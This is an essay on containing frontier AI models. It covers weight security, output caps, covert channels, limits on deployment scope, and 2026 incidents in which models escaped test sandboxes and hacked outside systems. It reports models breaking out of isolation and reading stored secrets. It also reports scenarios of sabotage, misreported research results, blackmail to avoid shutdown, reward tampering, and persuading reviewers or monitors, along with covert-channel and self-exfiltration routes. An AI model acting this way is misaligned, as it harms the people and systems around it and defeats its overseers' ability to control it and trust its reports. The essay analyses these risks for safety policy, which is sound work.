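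Public services have to rely mostly on monitoring. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's answers. A model picks each token partly at random, but if the developer fixes the starting point of the random numbers, a second computer can repeat the calculation and check whether the model would have given that answer. An answer that someone has altered to carry hidden data will tend not to match. The check has to allow small mismatches because, as Rinberg and colleagues note, the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. It would also miss a message that the model itself encoded in its choice of words, because the second computer would produce the same words.

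### Making a tighter cap bearable

Compression helps the defender too, because text compresses better than weights do. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to predict each token and recorded only the information needed to correct the prediction. Using versions of the model adapted to particular topics, they losslessly compressed real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size as tokens, or less than 2 bits a token. At 2 bits a token, a cap of 100 bytes a second would let out 400 tokens a second. Under the same cap, a thief would again need 6.3 years to send out the 2-terabyte weights, even after compressing them a hundredfold.

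Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model attempted a problem, sent a much stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revised its answer. The stronger model had to send out only its ten replies, one bit each. Of the problems that the small model had failed and the stronger one could solve, the small model solved between 7 and 72 per cent this way, depending on the benchmark. Rinberg and colleagues therefore suggest a layered system in which the most capable model never sends out text and a weaker model outside writes the answers.

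The results are less impressive on a closer look, partly because the stronger model could see the correct answer when it replied. On the easier benchmarks, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from reconsidering the problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the method rescued 7.9 per cent of those problems, against 6.5 per cent without the stronger model's help. A laboratory that wanted its best model for original research would lose most of the model's value under such a limit.

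Thiergart and colleagues propose milder ways to reduce the amount of data leaving the enclave. The developer can remove the model's written reasoning from its answers, combine many results into one, or let out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models in the wider network then carry out. If the reasoning is removed, people outside the enclave can no longer read it for signs of misbehaviour, so any monitoring of it would have to take place inside, using software that the developer had approved in advance.

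A cap on a cable's data rate also does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, and the draft itself has staff carry by hand, on encrypted media, any transfer that exceeds the cap. Searches and the two-person rule therefore matter as much as the cap. Nor does the cap protect small secrets. At 10 kilobytes a second, 864 megabytes can leave in a day, which is ample for a training method or a harmful program.

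### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer wants the results but does not want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. In an AI laboratory, the model takes the place of the untrusted program, and its own weights are among the confidential data.

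Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can write something for its owner to read later. Legitimate channels carry information that the program is supposed to send. His example is the bill for the program's services, which could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. Covert channels are not meant for communication. A program could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Such a signal is faint and slow, but codes from information theory can get a message through as long as the signal is not zero.

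The simplest rule would forbid a confined program to call any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He proposed that the customer trust the operating system and determine everything the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The operating system might slow the program down or make unnecessary disk requests so that an observer learned nothing from the machine's behaviour. Where that was too wasteful, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting the capacity of the covert channels. The cap on a weight enclave similarly limits a legitimate channel, and the shielding on the racks limits a covert one.

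Finding all the channels is harder than limiting the known ones. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. One remedy was to give each program a private clock that advanced only with its own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users would still have a sense of time from outside the system.

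A large data centre has many possible covert channels. Thiergart and colleagues list shared power, cooling and fire suppression among the questions their draft leaves open, and a model that could vary its own workload could presumably vary the building's demand for power. At 10 bits a second, a hidden channel would take about 50,000 years to send 2 terabytes of weights, but about 13 minutes to send a message of a thousand characters. Isolation is therefore a much better defence against the escape of a whole model than against a model sending a short message to an accomplice.

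When Lampson described the confinement problem in 1973, he set aside the danger that an untrusted program might keep every secret and still not do what its supplier promised. He saw no general technical solution to this except to certify the program, but noted that the customer would at least have the incorrect results as evidence. Users of a capable AI model may not have that evidence, because they may be unable to tell that a result is wrong. An alignment condition addresses a problem close to the one Lampson set aside.

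### Questions and answers from a sealed room

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then researchers at Oxford, considered the narrowest useful form of confinement, an "oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. People act on answers, and a system with goals outside its box could choose its answers for their effect.

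Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to design an agent that would have no reason to seek power in the outside world. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the agent's screen. At each step, the agent displays text, and the operator types a reply and awards a score between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise its total score for the current session only. If the operator opens the door, the session ends at once and every remaining step scores zero. Anything the agent causes outside the room comes too late to affect its score for the session, so it gains nothing by seeking power there.

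Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. The agent has to learn how the world works, and it might come to believe, falsely, that its score is whatever number the computer's memory finally holds, even if somebody changes that number after the session. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the true one. An agent with this belief would have a motive to trick the operator into having the number changed.

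Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent favor theories that need little memory. The agent gives each theory of the world an initial probability proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the theory needs to predict events during a session and β is a number between 0 and 1. A theory that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory, so a small β makes it very improbable. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1.

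The proof depends on the strong assumptions that the true theory of the world is among those the agent considers, that the harmful theories need more memory, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues offer informal arguments for earlier sessions. No one could run the algorithm, since it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

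Cohen and colleagues sketch a room made of a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around each inner layer and a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus with the operator inside. They consider the design elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

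The important assumption for an international agreement is that the agent's only aim is its score in the current session. The sealed room removes the agent's motive to interfere with the outside world only if this holds. A model with any other aim could put a harmful suggestion in its answer for the operator to take outside. The theorem covers containment combined with a known and very limited aim, so it does not support premise 4 of the argument for substitution, which has to hold for models whose aims nobody knows. Even the agent in the proof has an incentive to be convincing, but it has an incentive to be correct only to the extent that the operator can detect errors. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they expect operators to discover bad answers over time and learn from them.

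### The argument that containment is impossible

A well-known objection holds that no containment can be guaranteed, however good the building. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases this objection on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

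Suppose a perfect harm-checker could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so the harm-checker could determine whether T stops. Since T could be any program, this would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm-checker.

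Applying this result to containment depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define the term. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy has to sort every harmful action from every harmless one. A weight enclave stops all large transfers, harmful or not, so the hardware can enforce the cap without any prediction of what the model will do, just as a developer can switch a computer off without solving the halting problem. Lampson had already observed that confinement is a constraint someone can impose on a program while it runs, rather than a property of the program.

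The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers prove properties of restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling, but argue that this will not help with superintelligence. They say a machine that is to deal with epidemics or poverty must be able to run any computation and take in the state of the world. That may be right about the model, but the devices around it can be as simple as their designers like. An engineer can analyse a circuit that passes 10 kilobytes a second without knowing anything about the program that sends data through it.

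The objection has more force against people or software that review the model's answers one by one, because a reviewer does have to judge which answers are harmful. Reviewers can refuse whatever they do not fully understand, and no theorem rules that out. But a laboratory runs a model more capable than its staff to get answers the staff could not have produced, and the staff will not be able to fully check many of them.

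## Restricted deployment scope

Even if a laboratory isolates its model well, someone has to use it, or there would be no reason to keep it. Deployment scope consists of limits on users, tasks, tools and scale, and an agreement can add a fifth limit on what anyone may do with the results. The wording of each limit can be precise enough to enforce or so loose that almost any use would comply. The wordings in this section are illustrative.

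| Limit on | Precise enough to enforce | Too vague to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The 40 people named in the annex, each logging in from inside the facility | Trusted partners |
| Tasks | Finding and repairing flaws in the 12 listed programs | Defensive purposes |
| Tools and connections | Text in and text out, with no ability to run code and no outside network link | Suitable limits on autonomy |
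| Scale | At most 500 copies at once, on listed chips | Small-scale research use |
| Outputs | Written reports only, each approved by two named reviewers, with no use as training data | Responsible handling of results |

The precise wordings refer to things that someone can list or count, such as users, connections and chips. Tasks are harder to define this way because a task depends partly on its purpose. A company that wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it can type the same request. Hardware can enforce a limit on connections, since a model without a network link cannot use one whatever its instructions, but enforcing a limit on tasks requires a person or a program to judge every request.

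Even a precisely worded restriction can fail to achieve its purpose. If one of the 40 named people passes on questions from a hundred colleagues, the developer has kept to the list, but the model in effect has 140 users.

### Releases to selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Roughly 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's cloud service offered the model in only one region, and only to organisations on an allow-list.

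According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a few members of a private online forum had unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, and they went on using it regularly. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of the company's past practices. They reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. They did not need to steal the weights, because they could use the model by sending it requests.

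In June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, put the number of firms with access at about 200, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft. Firms of that size could easily give access to thousands of employees and contractors. An agreement meant to keep the number of users small should therefore count people instead of organisations.

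OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model in the same month, at the US government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 government-approved companies took part in the preview. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default. A short preview gives the developer time to find problems, but restrictions imposed as a condition of international permission would have to last as long as the model remained dangerous. The Mythos restrictions are a closer precedent, since a later version, Mythos 5.1, also went only to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

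### The order on foreign nationals

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that redirected many requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order therefore restricted internal use as well as sales.

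Nationality is a fairly precise criterion, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify it in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because the order took effect at once, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. A legally clear limit on users can therefore be unworkable if the developer has never collected the information needed to apply it. A list of named people avoids this problem, but only for a model with few users.

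The government's underlying concern was about tasks. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix whatever was wrong with it. In the company's tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. This is one side's account, since Anthropic had an interest in having the order lifted and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It still illustrates why task limits are difficult, because much of the skill used to repair code is also useful for attacking it.

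Commerce let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners" on June 26. That phrase would be too vague for a treaty, but in practice the government approved a specific set of organisations. On June 30 Commerce removed the need for a licence to export Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also sets its filters to refuse many requests that it believes are harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them reaches only low-risk material. It thinks a completely jailbreak-proof model is probably impossible. If so, any developer with many users would eventually breach a clause that banned a task outright. The parties to an agreement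 would have to specify how much failure they tolerate, and a filter's success rate against one known technique is weak evidence of how well it would block techniques that nobody has reported.

Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that the order also stretched export law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology, to cover the mere use of a model. A government that promised other states to restrict its developers would want firmer legal authority.

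### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with Democrat Lori Trahan in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary could do so on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

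An order could apply only to particular people, purposes or channels of access, which roughly match limits on users, tasks and connections. It could also depend on whether the developer has put specified safeguards or security measures in place. The Secretary could therefore allow a use to continue only while the model was adequately secured, which would amount to a containment condition in domestic law.

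The separate mention of internal use matters because the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A treaty that borrowed this definition and restricted only deployment would not affect a laboratory's own use of its model, or a contractor's work on developing it. The bill avoids this gap by naming all three activities. Its orders would also extend, by default, to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid an order by distilling the model into a new one.

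Under these emergency powers, a provisional order lapses after 45 days at most and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order in a hearing, and that each violation could cost a developer up to $10 million per day. The bill lets a developer use its model until the government finds a danger, whereas an agreement based on conditional permission would require the developer to satisfy the conditions before starting.

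The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The bill would therefore do little to reassure China, which would probably worry most about what the American government did with a powerful model. The exclusion may still be sensible in a law about companies.

None of these provisions limits scale, though a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closer. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, and would require them to build the means to do so. A developer that could slow a model on command could presumably also limit it to an agreed number of copies.

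### Influence through approved outputs

Suppose ten named chemists may ask a model about industrial catalysts. The model has no tools and replies only in text. If each chemist asks 50 questions a day and each answer runs to 500 tokens, the model sends out 250,000 tokens a day, or about a megabyte, far below the illustrative outbound cap of 864 megabytes a day. Each chemist can read the day's answers in less than an hour and a half and test the more promising suggestions in the laboratory.

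Scope limits are most convincing when a model has few users and they are experts in the subject of its answers, as with a group of ten approved chemists. Even so, a chemist who confirms that a catalyst works may fail to notice that it slowly breaks down into something poisonous, or that the model steered the group away from a better one. If the chemists publish a method they got from the model, anyone can use it, even though only ten people can use the model itself.

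The number of people allowed to use a model is a poor guide to the number it can affect. If a model wrote security software that a company ships worldwide, the agreement could restrict the model's users, tasks, tools and computing as tightly as before, but the code would run on hundreds of millions of machines. Similarly, Anthropic notes in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that repairs by about 50 partners reduce the risk for billions of end users. If a model hid a flaw in one of those repairs, the flaw could reach the same people in the same update.

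Review before release is the natural safeguard, but it depends on reviewers being able to judge what they read. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library known for its security and used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. It was presumably accidental, and developers who specialise in security had missed it. Reviewers would probably do worse against a flaw that a capable model was trying to hide.

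Checking and fixing the flaws also takes a lot of work. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it estimated to be serious in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Human experts, mostly at outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them and found that 90.6 per cent were real. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, of which 75 had been patched. The low number of patches is partly because the usual 90-day period for repairs had only recently begun, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

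Flaw reports are also among the easier outputs to check, because an expert can reproduce the flaw. Checking a repair is harder, since the reviewer must also make sure that the new code introduces no other weakness. Reproducing reported flaws does not reveal any that the model noticed but left out. An agreement could reasonably restrict a model to outputs that people can test independently and require the developer to produce no more of them than its reviewers can check. This would exclude much of the work for which a developer would want a model more capable than its staff.

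### Internal use for AI research

A laboratory that uses its model only to design the next one seems to comply with a very narrow scope, even though the next model will probably be more capable and may later have millions of users. The laboratory has no customers, its users are vetted employees, and the results need not leave the building. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is meant mainly for a laboratory that operates in nearly this way.

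Internal use can also be less restricted than public use. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running without their usual guardrails, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that they did it to steal the answers to a test, although no one had told them to. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, in incidents going back to April. The tests were authorised. Limiting tasks restricts what staff may ask a model to do, but the model may still choose a means that nobody approved.

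A laboratory's internal use of a model could also produce more text than people can review. If a laboratory ran 10,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, they would produce 500,000 tokens a second, 200 times the illustrative cap on output leaving the enclave. At an ordinary reading speed, about 100,000 people would have to read without a break to keep up. The laboratory could summarise the work or check samples of it, but it would depend on the summaries being accurate or on having sampled the right parts.

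Human reviewers may also be less capable than the model at the research. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar time budget achieved 23 per cent. The researchers could check that result by measuring the improvement, but they would have no comparable score for whether a new model had acquired an unwanted aim.

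Anthropic warned in its June report, quoted in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. If an agreement permits a model to design its successor, a reviewer would have to judge whether the successor is aligned before approving it. Containment conditions were supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

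Letting a facility run finished models but not train new ones would most clearly exclude such work, but it would also stop the frontier development that the permission is meant to allow. A narrower rule might ban only research that the model itself leads or designs, but it is hard to say when a model's contribution amounts to that. Goldstein reports that AI models were already writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's code in June, so nearly every experiment there probably included some work by a model. The FRONTIER Act's clause on later models has a related weakness, because it covers a model trained on a restricted model's outputs but perhaps not one whose structure and training program the restricted model only designed.

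IFP proposes thresholds for specific research activities likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, governments would encourage developers to shift computing and staff to safety research, or to running existing models and building applications for them. The second option limits the work done inside the laboratory but increases the number of outside users. It might also narrow the gap between what a company's own staff can use and what everyone else can, and so reduce the power of those with internal access. But if a model is dangerous in public hands, states would have to decide whether internal or public use worried them more.

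Another approach is to limit how fast AI can improve itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles for legislation from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one of them is a "speed limit" on this self-improvement. Such a limit could, for example, make a developer wait a fixed time before using a new model to make AI more capable. The length of the wait is easy to write into an agreement, but the work that has to wait is much harder to define, because a tool that speeds up safety experiments will often speed up other training too. The delay would give the developer time to test the model before starting work on the next one. How useful that time is depends on how much the tests can reveal about the model's aims.

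## What harm a contained model could still do

Premise 4 is that a misaligned model can do only limited harm while the containment conditions are in force. To test this, suppose a laboratory protects its weights at SL5, runs its model on an air-gapped network and allows only the users and tasks on a written list. Suppose also that training has given the model an unintended aim that nobody has noticed.

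A contained model could still lead to serious harm by at least six routes. In the table, a condition "blocks" a route if the route fails while the condition holds, and "slows" it if it makes the harm smaller or harder to cause.

| Route to harm | Weight security | Isolation | Limits on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights and use by others | Blocks weaker attackers, slows the strongest states | Slows, through the cap on outgoing data | Slows, because fewer people have access |
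| Self-exfiltration | Slows | Blocks over the network, slows by other means | Slows, by withholding tools |
| Attacks over a network | Leaves untouched | Blocks for outside targets, leaves internal ones untouched | Slows, by withholding tools |
| Sabotage of research or of successor models | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Blocks only if the permitted tasks exclude AI research |
| Influence on staff and officials | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Slows, by reducing the number of people the model deals with |
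| Harmful work that reviewers approve | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Slows, by limiting the kind and amount of work |

Weight security and containment work well against harms that require something to leave the building without permission, such as a copy of the weights or the network traffic of an attack. They are much less effective when the harm comes through work the laboratory wants from the model.

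### Routes that need a way out

RAND's security levels address theft directly. A theft is worse if the model is misaligned, because the thief gets its unintended aims along with its abilities and will probably run it without an enclave or any limit on its use.

A cap on outgoing data slows a model that sends out its own weights as much as it slows a spy. The model might have more success tricking or persuading a member of staff, since people carry the largest transfers by hand. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz is unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future self-exfiltration, and rejects its argument that it could limit the damage afterwards. But Anthropic serves customers over the internet, and an SL5 enclave that served only in-house staff would be much harder for a model to leave.

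An air gap also prevents the most familiar kind of cyberattack by putting other companies' servers out of reach, but systems inside the facility remain exposed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the models behind the July incident were also able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. In a sealed facility, a model with the same skill could attack the logs, monitors and access controls meant to contain it. A successful attack would harm nobody outside at first, but it would make every other route to harm easier.

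### The model as an insider

In the draft SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat. They are concerned that such a model could sabotage research or exfiltrate itself, and they write that the defences against this overlap substantially with those against hostile states. They expect to add measures specific to misaligned models in later versions.

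It is reasonable to call the model an insider, because it does its damage through access that somebody gave it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, starts from the US government's definition of insider risk. That definition covers harm done through authorised access, intended or not, so it fits a model that causes damage while pursuing a badly specified task. The paper focuses on models used inside government agencies and finds that the programmes for detecting human insiders have not yet adapted to them.

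The overlap that Thiergart and colleagues describe is larger for self-exfiltration than for sabotage. Signed code, shielding and the data cap all make it harder for a model to get its weights out. To guard against human insiders, however, the draft relies heavily on vetting that doesn't apply to a model, including interviews with candidates and their referees, confidentiality agreements and restrictions on what people do after they leave.

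The rule that two people must approve critical operations works because two employees are unlikely to share a motive for betrayal. The American guidance on which the draft builds also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. But two copies of a model share whatever aims training gave them, and rotating copies does not change that, so an agreement should not accept a second copy as the second approver. The draft avoids this problem for the weights themselves by requiring at least one human custodian with the highest clearance.

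Two other features of the draft would matter if it were used in a treaty. Thiergart and colleagues let the building rules depend on whether a developer is worried mainly about stolen weights and keys, or also about sabotage and what they call autonomy threats, so a laboratory could build to protect against theft alone. They also let model-designed experiments use code that has not passed full human review. Running these experiments on confined machines outside the enclaves limits what they can access, but it does not ensure that the model has designed them well or reported the results accurately.

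### Harm through authorised work

Suppose the laboratory asks its model to run 200 experiments on a new way of detecting unwanted aims. The method works, but the model slightly misreports a few of the most important results, so the researchers drop the method. This could happen without the laboratory breaking any of the three containment conditions.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists sabotage as the first threat from autonomous models. The August edition sets out eight pathways to catastrophe, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains in pairs. A model could hold back effort on safety research or deliberately undermine it. It could plant flaws in code or training data to help later misaligned models. It could escape or keep unauthorised copies running inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers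 or decisions in major governments.

Only one of the eight, self-exfiltration, requires the weights to leave the developer. The two that concern other developers and governments mostly depend on those organisations using the model, so a strict limit on users would largely prevent them. The remaining five can happen in a laboratory with no outside users. An SL5 enclave would make unauthorised copies harder to run, because only approved code runs there and the cap keeps the weights from spreading through the wider network. The enclave would make no difference to sabotage or planted flaws.

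There is some evidence that models can behave in this way. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code, and mislabelled transcripts to affect what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, so they are poor evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary work. In an April risk update, Anthropic wrote that staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, so one model already had a real opportunity to interfere with the code and data a laboratory uses to build other models.

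A successor can also learn bad behavior without any plan to corrupt it. Much current training takes place in "environments", automated tasks that reward a model for succeeding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating could earn the reward. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and was willing to tamper with its own reward and evade safety monitoring. When Anthropic repeated the cybersecurity simulations on its public models, they did nothing as serious. Because all 80 environments could be cheated, the experiment does not show how few such environments would be enough to spoil a normal training run. But a model that built environments for its successor could do damage by leaving some of them easy to cheat.

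Human reviewers would not catch every such defect. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after repairs. Even so, it found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. These were ordinary human errors, and nobody was trying to hide the flaws. Reviewers have the same difficulty checking anything a capable model produces for outside use, such as a software fix with a hidden weakness.

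A contained model's influence is hard to limit because the people closest to it also help decide how long it stays contained. Lynch and colleagues recall earlier simulations in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A model might instead give good advice for months and then slant a single report on whether the laboratory could relax one of its rules. Officials who read that report would be relying on the model even if they had never used it. Limiting access to a few users reduces the number of people a model can influence, but those users may include the people with the most authority over it. An agreement could at least forbid a laboratory from using a model's work in any decision about that model's own permission.

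### The failures of summer 2026

Three organisations disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 that bear on how well containment works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models broke out of an isolated test of hacking ability and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of the company's tests were mistakenly run without isolation and that Claude models broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The UK AI Security Institute had given its test agents internet access on purpose, and its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

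Only OpenAI's incident involved models defeating isolation that was meant to be in place. The others are more informative about what models do when nothing stops them. Anthropic's rate of about one run in 23,500 is not comparable with AISI's of about one in 12, because Anthropic counted runs of many different tests in which a model could have reached the internet, while AISI repeated one hard challenge with the internet open. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model accounted for nine of AISI's ten runs, or about one in five of its 43 attempts. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means.

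A model's behaviour evidently depends a great deal on its circumstances. When Anthropic recreated the elements of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A model can have a long and nearly clean record and still behave badly in a situation its testers never thought of.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence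 was unambiguous.

Still, Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued anything beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what they had done. AISI saw more deception, including an attempt to win over the human reviewer of a software project. The reviewer refused, but AISI writes that several attempts nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on human vigilance. The incidents are good evidence that current models sometimes use methods their developers did not intend, but they do not establish that any model has pursued a lasting aim of its own, which is the more dangerous possibility for premise 4.

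Limits on users would not have prevented OpenAI's incident. According to CyberScoop, the model mainly responsible was for internal research only, and a small number of OpenAI staff used it.

Detection was often slow. OpenAI staff noticed early signs in late May. In June, on-call staff investigated suspicious activity after an alert, but decided the test could continue. The company did not connect its models to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January and came to light in August. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

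### Sandboxes and SL5 facilities

The tests behind these incidents took place in sandboxes, so they do not show that an SL5 facility would fail in the same way. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer. Software and settings separate it from a larger network that usually does reach the internet, so a single flaw or wrong setting may be enough to open it. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, whereas RAND's benchmark for SL5 calls for eight. An SL5 network also has no outside connection, so a model that got out of its virtual computer would still be inside a sealed building.

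The testers wanted to measure the most a model could do, so they switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic had considered these tests fairly low-risk because the scenarios were fictional. It now holds that a capable agent can be dangerous even in an environment with nothing sensitive in it.

Some of the evidence does apply to SL5 facilities. Anthropic and its testing partner believed without checking that an environment was sealed, and people who run an SL5 facility could make the same mistake about an internal barrier. Thiergart and colleagues would let models run experiments on confined machines, which are a kind of sandbox. OpenAI's incident makes it fairly plausible that a capable model could escape one and reach other machines in the facility, even if it never reached the outside world.

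### What the operators changed

All three organisations have since strengthened their isolation. OpenAI is moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and has added controls so that one compromised machine does not by itself give access to the internet. Anthropic now runs hacking tests without internet access by default and asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. Before a series of runs, testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision. Anthropic's computing clusters block outgoing traffic unless someone allows it, a change the company had begun before the incidents. AISI will require a positive reason for giving an agent internet access.

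The operators also monitor models as they work. Anthropic built a filter that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

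These measures do well against the incidents that prompted them. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's new blocking filters reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. But a model can evidently persuade an automated reviewer to approve harmful work. One set of Anthropic's monitors, which examine a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation convinced the monitor too.

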